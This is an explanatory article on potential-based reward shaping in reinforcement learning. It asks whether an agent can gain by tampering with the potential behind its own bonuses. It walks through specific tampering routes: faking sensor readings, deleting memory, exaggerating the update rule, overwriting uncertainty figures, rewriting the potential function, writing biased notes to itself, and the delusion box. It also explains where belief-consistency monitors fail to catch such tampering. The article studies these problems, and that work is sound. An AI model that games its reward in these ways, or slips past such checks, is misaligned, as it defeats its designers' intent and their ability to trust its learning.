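# When an agent can tamper with the potential that shapes its own reward

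## Shaping rewards, potentials and the invariance proof

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. When a task's own reward comes too rarely to learn from, designers can add small bonuses, a technique called reward shaping. For example, an agent searching a maze may wander for thousands of steps before it first reaches the exit, so the designers add bonuses for getting closer to the exit or entering a new corridor. But the agent may learn to collect the bonuses and neglect the exit. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a form of bonus that avoids this problem because it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Each bonus is the difference between two potentials, where a potential is a number that rates how promising a situation is.

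Their potentials depended on the agent's position in the world. Later methods also compute potentials from the agent's internal state, meaning its memory, beliefs, and estimates of value and uncertainty. An agent that can alter its internal state might therefore also be able to alter its bonuses. Whether this would benefit the agent depends on the proof of the 1999 theorem and its assumptions.

### Rewards, returns and policies

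The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and gives the agent a reward R(s, a, s′). The environment also sets the distribution of the first state, s₀. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

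The return is the sum of the agent's rewards over a whole run, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, and there may be several optimal policies.

Shaping adds a bonus, F, to each reward, R. The designers want R maximised, but the agent trains on R + F. They hope that a policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R alone, a property called policy invariance.

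### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known failure of a shaping term comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The bicycle was a computer simulation (Randløv, 1998, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*). The agent received the bicycle's lean, the position of the handlebars and how fast each was changing. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. For balancing alone, a penalty for each fall was enough, though the agent needed about 500 falls on average before it learned to balance.

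Riding to a distant goal is harder to discover by accident, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal. In their first experiments, they did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it was rewarded for approaching the goal during half of each lap and lost nothing by moving away again.

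Suppose the bonus is one point for each metre by which the distance to the goal shrinks, and nothing when the distance grows. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the distance shrinks by 60 metres during each lap. Seventeen laps therefore earn 1,020 points, more than the 1,000 points for riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away, and the agent can keep circling indefinitely (derived here, without discounting). More training would not fix this, because circling is the best policy for the reward the agent receives.

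The obvious fix is to subtract points for each metre lost at the same rate as the agent earns them for each metre gained. A lap then earns 60 points and loses 60, for a net of zero. The 1999 theorem extends this fix to any measure of progress and to discounted rewards.

### Why the bonuses cancel

Let Φ be a function that assigns a potential to every state. The shaping term for a move from s to s′ is

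F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gets credit for the potential of the state it enters, the arrival value, and pays the potential of the state it leaves, the departure value. The factor γ in front of the arrival value is there because of discounting, as becomes plain when the bonuses of a whole run stand under one another. The bonus of step t enters the return multiplied by γᵗ:

| Step | Credited on arrival | Subtracted on departure |
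|---|---|---|
| 0 | γΦ(s₁) | Φ(s₀) |
| 1 | γ²Φ(s₂) | γΦ(s₁) |
| 2 | γ³Φ(s₃) | γ²Φ(s₂) |
| … | … | … |
| n − 1 | γⁿΦ(sₙ) | γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁) |

Each arrival value turns up again one row lower as a departure value, with the same power of γ, and the two cancel. Only the boundary terms survive, the last arrival and the first departure:

total bonus after n steps = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, because γⁿ does, leaving only −Φ(s₀). *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on reward models for robot arms, works through the same sum for its own shaping term. For tasks that end after finitely many steps, designers get the same result by setting the potential of every final state to zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only condition on Φ in that setting.

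So for every policy,

shaped return = real return − Φ(s₀).

The agent's choices don't affect Φ(s₀), so shaping subtracts the same number from every policy's score. This doesn't change their ranking, so the best policies are the same with and without shaping. The argument also works from any state s in the middle of a run. There, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the long-run value of every action, so the best action stays the same.

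The cancellation doesn't require Φ to be a good guide, so a potential that rates dead ends highly still preserves the optimal policies. A good potential changes the speed of learning. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) cite Eric Wiewiora's result that potential-based bonuses act like initial guesses about which states are worth reaching. Suppose one learner receives the bonuses, and a second receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its value estimates. Given the same experience, the two make identical updates and choose actions with identical probabilities.

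*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem rules out a policy that raises its total by looping, but single moves around a loop can still carry positive bonuses. It is therefore not quite right to say, as people sometimes do, that "a loop earns no bonus". *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives figures for a small navigation task in which an agent steps forward, turns round, steps back and turns round again, taking six actions, with γ = 0.99. If the bonus rewards only progress, the agent earns up to 0.118 per loop and collects about 2.0 by repeating it forever. In potential form, with potentials between −1 and 0, the agent still earns up to about 0.06 per loop. If it repeats the loop forever, these bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), at most 1, which is what every other policy collects from the same cell (derived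 here).

An example in the same paper shows that the guarantee does not ensure good learning. Halfway to the goal, the potential is −0.5. A step forward earns a bonus of at most 0.12, while a step into lava earns 0.5 because it ends the episode and so moves the agent to a potential of zero. A learner that considered only the next bonus would therefore step into the lava. Over the whole episode, however, the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, so the real reward determines which outcome is better.

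Conversely, among bonuses that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, the potential form is the only one that preserves the optimal policies in every environment (apart from rescaling the reward). Suppose a shaping term F does not have this form. Pick a dead-end state in which the agent stays forever without real reward. Define Φ(s) as minus the total discounted bonus the agent would collect by going straight from s to the dead end and staying there. Since F does not have the potential form, some move from s₁ to s₂ must have a bonus that differs from γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) by a nonzero amount Δ.

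We can now build an environment in which the agent starts at s₁ and has one choice. It can go directly to the dead end for a real reward of Δ/2, or go by way of s₂ for a real reward of 0, so the direct route is ahead by Δ/2. With the bonuses included, the direct route totals Δ/2 − Φ(s₁) and the detour totals Δ − Φ(s₁), which puts the detour ahead by Δ/2. The bonuses reverse the choice whether Δ is positive or negative. This half of the theorem still allows a bonus of some other form to be harmless in a particular environment, but the designers have no guarantee that it will be harmless in theirs.

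### Potentials over what the agent knows

Distance to a goal depends only on the agent's current state, but many useful bonuses do not. Okudo and Yamada wanted to reward an agent for reaching subgoals that people had suggested, such as the doorways in a four-room building. An agent can stand on the same spot having reached no subgoals or two, so the number reached depends on the history h, the record of states visited so far. They defined the potential Φ(h) as a constant times the number of subgoals reached in h. The potentials still cancel when hₜ replaces sₜ.

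When language models are trained to act over many turns, the potentials can depend even more directly on the learner. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from statistics over groups of the model's own attempts, and claims the classical guarantee only for fixed potentials. *TACO* (2026) defines the potential over the model's reasoning state. It probes the model before and after it uses a tool, scores both answers for correctness, and uses the difference as a reward. *TACO* uses the theorem to argue that this form of reward is sound, but claims no guarantee for the training process as a whole.

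A general theory of such potentials needs a model in which knowledge is part of the state. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) uses the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. The agent does not know which MDP it is in, so it starts with a prior probability for each candidate and revises these probabilities with evidence. A state of the BAMDP is a pair ⟨s, h⟩, where s is the ordinary state and h is the full history of states, actions and rewards so far. Each step adds one action, one reward and one state to h. The reward for an action is its expected real reward, given the beliefs that h supports.

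A policy in a BAMDP maps everything observed so far to a next action, so it is an entire learning algorithm. The paper calls a policy Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected return under the prior, counting any reward lost while learning.

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there gives a reward of 21 per step. Crossing to a nearby bush incurs a penalty of 5, and the bush has food worth 150 per step with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 420. Trying the bush, and returning if it is empty, is worth about 600 because the caterpillar can act on what it finds. An agent that plans as though its beliefs will never change compares 420 for the weed with 280 for staying at the bush whether or not it has food, so it never tries the bush. Many common learning algorithms plan roughly this way,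 which is one reason designers add bonuses for gathering information.

Such bonuses fit the potential form once the potential is a function of the whole history. (Lidayan and colleagues write φ(h) for what appears here as Φ(h).) The shaping term becomes

F(hₜ) = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁).

One natural choice for Φ(h) is the agent's certainty, measured as the negative entropy of its beliefs after h. Entropy measures how widely a belief spreads its probability over the alternatives, so negative entropy is high when the agent is nearly sure. With γ = 1, the shaping term is the drop in entropy at each step. This drop is the information gain, which was already in use as an exploration bonus.

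In the caterpillar example with γ = 0.95, the potential form gives this bonus the same discounted total whether the caterpillar stays on the weed or tries the bush (derived here). Before it tries the bush, its belief is split 10 to 90 between the two possible worlds. The entropy is 0.469 bits, so the potential is −0.469. If it stays on the weed forever, its belief does not change, and it receives 0.05 × 0.469, or about 0.023, at each step, for a discounted total of 0.469. If it crosses to the bush and tastes it, it receives 0.023 for the crossing and 0.469 for the discovery one step later, which is discounted to 0.446. It receives nothing after that, because it is certain and the potential stays at zero, so the total is again 0.469. The raw information gain would instead give 0.446 for trying the bush and nothing for staying, and a designer who scaled it up enough could make the caterpillar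 try the bush even where doing so was a mistake.

The potential Φ(h) can also be a count, such as the number of different states in the history h. With γ = 0.99 and ten states already visited, entering an eleventh gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 11 − 10 = 0.89, and returning to an old one gives 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.10 (derived here). Lidayan and colleagues observe that almost any exploration bonus can be written in this form by using the measure of knowledge or position behind the bonus as Φ.

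Their main result, Theorem 4.2, carries both halves of the 1999 theorem over to BAMDPs. For a bonus to guarantee that the optimal algorithm with shaping is Bayes-optimal for the original problem, it is necessary and sufficient that the bonus be potential-based on the BAMDP state. The proof of sufficiency is the table above with histories in place of states, and it ends in

expected shaped return = expected real return − Φ(h₀).

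A new complication is that rewards are part of the history, and so part of the state. If the bonuses also entered the history, shaping would change the states on which the potentials are defined. The full proof, in an appendix to the 2024 preprint of *BAMDP Shaping*, therefore adds the bonuses to the reward signal internally, without recording them in the history. To prove necessity, the paper puts all the prior's weight on a single MDP, so there is no uncertainty about which MDP the agent faces, and builds the same choice between a direct route and a detour. A corollary shows that a suboptimal algorithm within ε of the best shaped return is also within ε of the best real return.

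The theorem is about ranking learning algorithms and belongs to meta-reinforcement learning, where an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm. It does not by itself cover the ordinary case in which one algorithm trains one policy. Lidayan and colleagues have a separate result for that case, about potentials that only rise.

### The bandit experiment

Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem in that setting, on a problem with two slot-machine arms. One arm, chosen at random, pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent has 10 pulls. The agent is a small recurrent neural network. Before each pull, its inputs are which arm it pulled last, whether that arm paid, and how many pulls remain. An outer algorithm, A2C, trains the network over many such games to find and use the better arm.

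Without shaping, the networks at first switched between arms too much and improved slowly, so the researchers wanted to encourage them to keep pulling an arm that had paid out. They took the first arm that had paid out in a game and counted how often the agent had pulled it. In one condition this count was the potential, with a discount of 0.8 and a final potential of zero. In another, the count itself was the bonus. They ran 10 random seeds for each condition and measured regret, the expected payout lost by not always pulling the better arm. Choosing at random gives a regret of 4.

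The networks reached low regret sooner with the count as a potential than without shaping, and they still converged to the optimal strategy. When the count was a raw bonus, they converged to a strategy that stuck too firmly with the first arm to pay, and never reached the optimal regret. The raw bonus causes this in games where the bad arm happens to pay first. Another pull of that arm adds 1 to the bonus at once and keeps it higher on every later pull, whereas switching to the good arm adds only 0.8 in expected payout (derived here). In potential form, the count starts and ends at zero, so the discounted bonuses of any strategy sum to zero.

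This is a clear confirmation, but only in a very small environment and for potentials the agent cannot tamper with. The pull count came from the actual record of pulls, only the outer algorithm received the bonuses, and the agent could do nothing but choose an arm.

### What the proof takes for granted

The cancellation depends on four conditions. They hold almost automatically in a maze where each location has a fixed potential. When the potential is computed from the agent's internal state, whether each condition holds depends on how the agent is built.

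- The history is honest. In a BAMDP each step appends what happened, and no action edits or erases an earlier entry. Beliefs and memory count as functions of the history because the agent is supposed to compute them from it. If the agent can change its beliefs by some other route, −H(belief) is no longer a function of h.
- One rule Φ applies throughout. The arrival value of a state cancels against its departure value only if both come from the same function. Potentials that change over time need an argument of their own.
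- The potential is bounded. The definition of a potential in *BAMDP Shaping* admits any real-valued function, yet the proof pairs off the terms of an infinite sum, and that step needs γⁿΦ(hₙ) to vanish as n grows. A bound on Φ is enough to secure it when γ is below 1.
- The agent does not choose its start. The leftover −Φ(s₀), or −Φ(h₀), is the same for every policy because the first potential is in place before the agent first acts. If the agent could influence that number, a lower starting potential would mean a higher shaped return.

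## What counts as tampering, and what is only learning

The invariance proof assumes that an agent's beliefs are a function of an accurate history of its actions and observations. In a working system, a chain of calculations produces those beliefs and turns them into a bonus. An agent that can interfere with those calculations may be able to raise its potential without making progress or learning anything.

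### From the world to the bonus

Suppose a robot has to find out whether a pipe is leaking. It starts with a belief of 0.5 that there is a leak, and its sensor is right 80 percent of the time. To encourage it to inspect the pipe, its designers use its certainty as the potential Φ, measured as the negative entropy of its belief. Φ starts at −1 bit.

The sensor turns the state of the pipe into an observation, which the robot stores in memory. An update rule combines the stored readings into a belief. Another routine computes the entropy of that belief, which is the robot's uncertainty estimate. The potential is minus this estimate, and the shaping term turns successive potentials into bonuses. After one reading of "leak", an honest robot has a belief of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.72 bits, so its potential rises from −1 to −0.72.

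The robot could get a similar or larger rise by interfering at any link (figures derived here):

| Link | Interference | Effect on the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Holds the sensor under a tap, so that it reads "leak" | Rises from −1 to −0.72 |
| Memory | After one reading of each kind, deletes the "no leak" reading | Rises from −1 to −0.72 |
| Update rule | Treats the sensor as right 99 percent of the time | Reaches −0.08 after one reading, instead of −0.72 |
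| Uncertainty estimate | Writes zero over the entropy figure and leaves the belief at 0.5 | Rises from −1 to 0 |
| Potential | Rewrites the code of Φ to return 100 in every state | Rises from −1 to 100 |

The tap case differs from the others because the history remains accurate. It records that the robot held the sensor under a tap and that the sensor then read "leak". A correct update uses both facts and leaves the belief at 0.5, since the sensor would have read "leak" whether or not the pipe leaked. Staging an observation therefore raises the potential only if the update rule ignores how the observation came about.

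### Conditions that the designers relied on

An action can influence the potential without being tampering. Everything useful the robot can do influences it. Every reading changes the robot's belief, and the designers added the bonus to encourage those changes. The robot's motive does not separate tampering from learning either, because a robot that inspects the pipe purely to raise its potential is doing what the designers hoped for.

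*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines tampering in terms of the designers' assumptions. Designers assume that certain conditions will hold, and that under those conditions the reward function running on the machine will come to match the one they intended. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences that function by making one of those conditions fail.

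Their example is a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The reward function wrongly rewards rocks at first, and a user corrects it when the agent passes by. Elsewhere in the grid, two tiles switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. The designers assume that the agent won't walk around the user or step on the tiles. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will do both, setting both rewards to +1 and collecting rocks as well as diamonds.

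Walking around the user counts as tampering here even though it leaves the reward function unchanged. The pipe robot could do something similar by avoiding a scheduled calibration that would lower its confidence in the sensor.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from tampering with the reward function's inputs. A reward function usually relies on some relationship between the agent's observations and the features of the world that matter for the task. Designers expect that relationship to vary a little, for instance when an agent turns its head and its camera view changes. The agent tampers with the inputs when it pushes the relationship outside the intended range. In a second version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. Similarly, a hypothetical self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears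 to be at its destination, then stops driving.

The definition of tampering has to refer to features that matter for the task. If a picture is placed in front of a camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the world as a whole has not changed. But it no longer shows where the diamonds are.

The same approach works for shaping. Potential tampering means changing the computed potential in a way the designers assumed was impossible, rather than by making progress or learning honestly. Function tampering changes Φ itself, as in the last row of the table. Input tampering, as in the other four rows, leaves Φ fixed and corrupts its inputs.

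The proof assumes that the same rule applies throughout, which is no longer true after function tampering. It also assumes that the history is accurate, which input tampering violates. The potentials can still cancel after input tampering, and if they do, the agent gains nothing from it.

Changing the update rule is input tampering if Φ takes the belief as its input. If Φ takes the raw history instead, the update rule is part of Φ, and changing it is function tampering. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one predictive model might represent 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses these numbers would encourage opposite behaviour after a switch from one model to the other, although nothing in the world had changed. The switch would not affect an entropy potential, because entropy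 ignores the order of the numbers (derived here), but an update rule that exaggerates confidence could still distort it.

### The same act under two designers

This definition's weakness is that it depends on what the designers intended. Suppose two teams run identical robots that discard old readings when their memory fills up. The first team planned for this, while the second assumed a permanent log. The robots act alike and receive the same bonuses, yet only the second team's robot counts as tampering. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. An ordinary MDP lacks the information needed to identify tampering with a reward function, because someone must first decide which part of the environment counts as the reward function and which conditions should hold.

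Routes to reward that nobody thought of are harder to judge. The pipe robot's designers may never have considered taps, and so written no rule about them, but they plainly relied on the sensor being at the pipe. Everitt and colleagues allow for such implicit assumptions. However, designers who reconstruct their assumptions afterwards could call almost any disappointing behaviour tampering.

Whether an act counts as tampering inevitably depends partly on its purpose. An engineer who warms a thermometer to test an alarm does the same thing as someone who warms it to fake a fever. Still, it would help to have a test that does not require knowing what the designers intended.

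### What honest evidence can do to a belief

Probability theory supplies such a test for beliefs about facts that the agent cannot change. Before an agent looks at new evidence, it can list the possible results, the probability of each, and the belief it would hold afterwards. The average of those later beliefs must equal its present belief. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, derive this from the law of total probability. For a hypothesis θ and possible observations y₁, y₂ and so on,

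Σᵢ p(θ | yᵢ) p(yᵢ) = p(θ).

In one of their examples, an analyst thinks it equally likely that the chance of success in a series of trials is exactly one half or some unknown value. After five successes in a row, the probability of the second hypothesis has risen to 0.84. A sixth success, which has probability 0.80, would raise it to 0.90, while a failure, which has probability 0.20, would lower it to 0.60. The average of these two possible values, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.84.

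Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the rule its popular name. A way of updating that raises a belief whatever happens violates the rule, because it does not respond to evidence. The essay illustrates this with the witch trials. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they concluded that the devil had detained her.

The agent can expect honest evidence to reduce its uncertainty, but not to shift its belief in a particular direction on average. The pipe sensor is equally likely to read "leak" or "no leak", which moves the robot's belief in a leak from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, so the average stays at 0.5. Either reading lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72, a reduction of about 0.28 bits. If the robot instead overwrites its belief with certainty that there is a leak, it removes the whole bit and raises the average belief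 from 0.5 to 1 (derived here).

Both halves of the test are needed because each detects tampering that the other misses. A robot that nudges its belief from 0.5 to 0.6 without looking removes only 0.03 bits of uncertainty, well within what the sensor could provide, but it fails the check on the average because the direction of the change was foreseeable. A robot that treats its sensor as 99 percent reliable passes that check, since its belief goes to 0.99 or 0.01 with equal probability, but it removes 0.92 bits when one reading could supply only 0.28 (derived here).

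The exaggeration does affect the average at the next reading. Suppose the first reading was "leak", so the belief is 0.99 when it should be 0.8. The second reading will disagree with the first 32 percent of the time, which returns the belief to 0.5. Otherwise the belief rises to 0.9999. The average is 0.84, so someone who knows the sensor can predict that the belief will fall on average (derived here). The robot could not detect the problem from its own figures, because it expects a disagreement only 2 percent of the time. The test therefore has to use correct probabilities, and an agent that has tampered with its update rule may not supply them.

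*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows in a related setting why a steady average is not enough. It studies agents that learn which reward function to pursue while already pursuing it. It calls a learning process unriggable if the agent's choice of policy cannot change the expected result of the learning. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has probability one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping, because it is easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win.

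They therefore define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment. They illustrate it with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the average is the same whichever parent the child asks, but the choice of parent can still change the result. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks a career by picking a parent. A pipe robot that tosses an internal coin and becomes certain of the result is like the child whose parents answer at random. Its average belief stays at 0.5, but what it learns doesn't depend on the pipe.

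A monitor can still check part of this from the beliefs alone, without information about the sensor. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure the uncertainty of a belief π as π(1 − π), and its movement as the sum of its squared changes. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the source of the evidence. A genuine first reading of the pipe gives 0.09 for both. If the robot then overwrites its belief of 0.8 with certainty, the belief moves by only 0.04 while uncertainty falls by 0.16 (derived here). Such a gap would be detectable over many runs.

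The check cannot detect a faulty jump from 0.5, because any jump from there gives equal values for the belief's movement and the fall in its uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin note that it would miss beliefs that always go from one half to three quarters. It would also miss a robot that overwrites 0.5 with certainty. A failed check does not prove tampering either. When Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events, beliefs moved on average 20 percent more than their uncertainty fell. People who overreact to news or forget what they knew before can produce this pattern without tampering. The expected-evidence test detects beliefs that the evidence does not justify, but telling a fault from tampering requires the designers' conditions.

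The expected-evidence test must also be restricted to facts that the agent cannot change. A robot that repairs the pipe should become confident that there is no leak, and this shift is foreseeable and correct. A robot that smashes the pipe becomes certain that there is a leak, and it earns the same rise in potential with an accurate belief. The test does not apply to either robot, because each one changes whether the pipe leaks. Whether smashing the pipe is tampering or just a bad way to earn a badly chosen bonus depends on what the designers ruled out.

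### The delusion box

The classic case of a corrupted input is the delusion box, a thought experiment from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). The box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At first it passes every observation through unchanged, but at each step the agent can give it a program that replaces the incoming observation with anything the agent likes.

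Ring and Orseau consider four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. A reward-seeking agent, whose reward is part of its observation, sets the box to show the maximum reward. If it expects to average half the maximum without the box, it will do this by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. A goal-seeking agent makes the box display the observations that would count as reaching its goal. An agent that scores points for predicting its inputs makes the box produce a predictable sequence.

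The fourth agent seeks knowledge, and its score rises as its history rules out more of the environments it might be in. It can learn from output it has programmed itself that there is a box, but nothing about the world behind it. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not use the box consistently. Their argument is informal and covers a version of the agent that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

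The first three agents meet the designers' conditions for tampering with their inputs, and Everitt and colleagues treat the delusion box as the same problem. The expected-evidence test gives more mixed results. If the pipe robot programs a box to show "leak" and then becomes more certain, it fails the test, because its own program explains the reading. The prediction-seeking agent can pass, because its score depends on its inputs and it can predict every one correctly while knowing that it has learned nothing about the world. The box can therefore raise a potential computed from observations or successful predictions in a way that it cannot raise one computed from well-updated beliefs.

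### Easy questions, forgetting and biased notes

An agent can also choose what to find out. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, asks whether people who want to believe something can arrange to receive mostly favourable evidence. Suppose someone reads a creationist book to make themselves doubt evolution. The reader expects facts that are awkward for evolution, so the book will strengthen their doubts only if the facts are more awkward than expected, and will weaken their doubts if the facts are less awkward. Salow concludes that nobody can knowingly bias an inquiry in this way, because knowing how the evidence was selected changes what it supports.

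But an agent can choose a question that is easy to settle. The robot might also be able to inspect a second pipe that does not matter, using a sensor that is right 95 percent of the time. One reading there removes 0.71 bits of uncertainty, against 0.28 for the important pipe (derived here). If the robot's potential adds up its certainty about both pipes, it would get a larger immediate bonus for inspecting the one that doesn't matter. The robot still updates its beliefs honestly, and it breaks no condition unless the designers specified which pipe to inspect first.

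The fault lies in the potential. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as how much the agent's learning raises the best expected return it can achieve. By that measure, a fact that cannot improve any decision has no value, however much entropy it removes. Everitt and colleagues likewise distinguish input tampering from visiting states to which a reward function assigns too much reward. The robot would be tampering if it deleted the important pipe from the list of questions used to compute the potential, because that would change Φ.

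Forgetting is harder to classify. Suppose the robot takes one reading and deletes it if it is "no leak". Half the time its belief ends at 0.8, and half the time it stays at 0.5, for an average of 0.65 instead of 0.5 (derived here). The average rises only if the robot also forgets that it deletes "no leak" readings. If it remembers, it can infer from an empty record that the reading was "no leak", so its belief falls to 0.2 and the average returns to 0.5. Salow makes the same point about a friend who has promised to tell you if you are popular and to say nothing otherwise.

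A robot that forgets all its readings, whatever their values, returns to a belief of 0.5 every time. Its average belief stays the same, but its uncertainty rises by 0.28 bits. Learning from evidence can raise uncertainty on a particular occasion but never on average, so this change is not learning. The loss may still be acceptable if the designers planned for a limited memory. If the robot forgets in order to learn the same thing again, a raw bonus for information gain would reward it each time it relearns, while a potential-based bonus would first penalize it for the loss.

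Salow sets aside one way of misleading yourself that does work. You could ask a friend to tell you in a year that you are popular, knowing that you will have forgotten the request by then. An agent that writes biased notes to itself does much the same. If the pipe robot records three "leak" readings that it never took, and later trusts the file, its belief will go from 0.5 to 0.985 (derived here). When the robot reads the file, it updates correctly on what seems to be a reliable record, so nothing looks wrong at that point. The test has to start before the robot writes the note, when anyone who knew the plan could have predicted the result. A truthful note passes because nobody can predict beforehand whether it will record "leak" or "no leak".

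### The noisy television

Curiosity bonuses often reward an agent for observations it fails to predict, on the theory that it has yet to learn about the places that surprise it. As Lidayan and colleagues recount, such an agent can get stuck in front of a television that changes channels at random, because it can never predict the next picture and so keeps earning the bonus. The opposite bonus, for predicting the next observation accurately, can lead an agent to stare at a blank wall.

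Neither agent is tampering in the usual sense. The television is part of the world, the camera shows it accurately, and the agent's memory and update rule can both work correctly. Its beliefs about fixed facts also pass the expected-evidence test, since random pictures give it no reason to change them. The problem is that the bonus measures unpredictability when the designers wanted to reward learning, and they can fix this by changing what the bonus measures.

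The agent would be tampering if it had no television to watch and instead shook its own camera until the picture became unpredictable. It would earn the same bonus, but by disturbing the relationship between its observations and the world, and most designers would have assumed that it would leave the camera alone. Switching on a television falls somewhere between the two, because the designers may or may not have meant the agent to touch the switch.

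Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent resists the delusion box, but it might also be drawn to the television. It assumes that its environment is a deterministic computer program, so every random picture rules out the programs that would have produced a different one. The agent counts ruling out programs as gaining knowledge, so it would keep gaining knowledge from static indefinitely (derived here).

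## Why inflating one's own potential can pay nothing

An agent that tampers to raise its own potential gets a larger bonus on that step. But the shaping bonus is based on the change in potential, so the raised potential is subtracted when the agent moves to the next state. Whether the agent gains overall depends on all the bonuses that follow, and simple algebra gives their sum.

### Where a profit could come from

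In an honest run, the arrival value at each step equals the departure value. Tampering might break that equality, so let cₜ be the arrival value at step t and dₜ the departure value. The bonus for moving from step t to step t + 1 is then γcₜ₊₁ − dₜ, and over T steps the discounted bonuses sum to

(γc₁ − d₀) + γ(γc₂ − d₁) + γ²(γc₃ − d₂) + … , ending with the bonus for arriving at step T.

Collecting the terms with the same power of γ gives (derived here)

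total bonus = −d₀ + Σ γᵗ(cₜ − dₜ) + γᵀc_T,

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1.

This identity holds for any numbers, whether they come from an honest belief, a forged one or a random number generator. If cₜ = dₜ at every step, the middle sum is zero and only the usual two boundary terms remain.

Tampering can therefore raise the total in only three ways. The agent can lower the potential it starts from, make some arrival value exceed the departure value at the same step, or finish with a high potential before γᵀ becomes negligible. If it does none of these, it gets the same total no matter how high it raises the potential in between.

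### The confidence register

Suppose an agent stores its confidence in a register as a number between 0 and 1, and the designers use that number as the potential. The discount factor is 0.9 and the register holds 0.2. The agent can overwrite the register with 1.0 without learning anything.

On the step when it overwrites the register, its bonus is 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.7. After that, it enters and leaves every step with a potential of 1.0, so each bonus is 0.9 × 1.0 − 1.0 = −0.1. With discounting, these losses add up to 0.9, for a total of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. An agent that leaves the register alone gets 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02 at every step for ever, which also adds up to −0.2. Other ways of using the register give the same result (derived here):

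| What the agent does | First bonus | Second bonus | Each later bonus | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the register at 0.2 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.2 |
| Overwrites it with 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Overwrites it with 1.0, then restores 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.82 | −0.02 | −0.2 |
| Erases it to 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

The discounted total is always −d₀, where d₀ is the potential the register held before the agent first acted, so forging a larger value does not help. If the agent could set the register to 100, it would gain 89.8 at once and then lose 10 per step, and the discounted total would still be −0.2.

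*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* splits each bonus into two parts, which makes it easier to see why the totals agree:

F = [Φ(next) − Φ(current)] − (1 − γ)Φ(next).

The part in brackets rewards the agent for a change in potential. The rest subtracts a fraction of the potential at each step, here a tenth. Raising the register from 0.2 to 1.0 adds 0.8 once and increases the subtraction from 0.02 to 0.10 per step. At a discount factor of 0.9, losing an extra 0.08 per step forever exactly cancels the 0.8 gain. The cancellation is incomplete if the run stops after five steps, when the agent that overwrote the register has collected 0.39, against −0.08 for the one that left it alone.

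If the potential is negative, the per-step penalty becomes a reward. The pipe robot from before uses its certainty as its potential and starts at −1 bit. If it does nothing, it receives 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 1. If it overwrites its entropy figure with zero, it receives 1 immediately and nothing afterwards (derived here). It sees no penalty for the forgery, but it gives up future rewards of the same total value.

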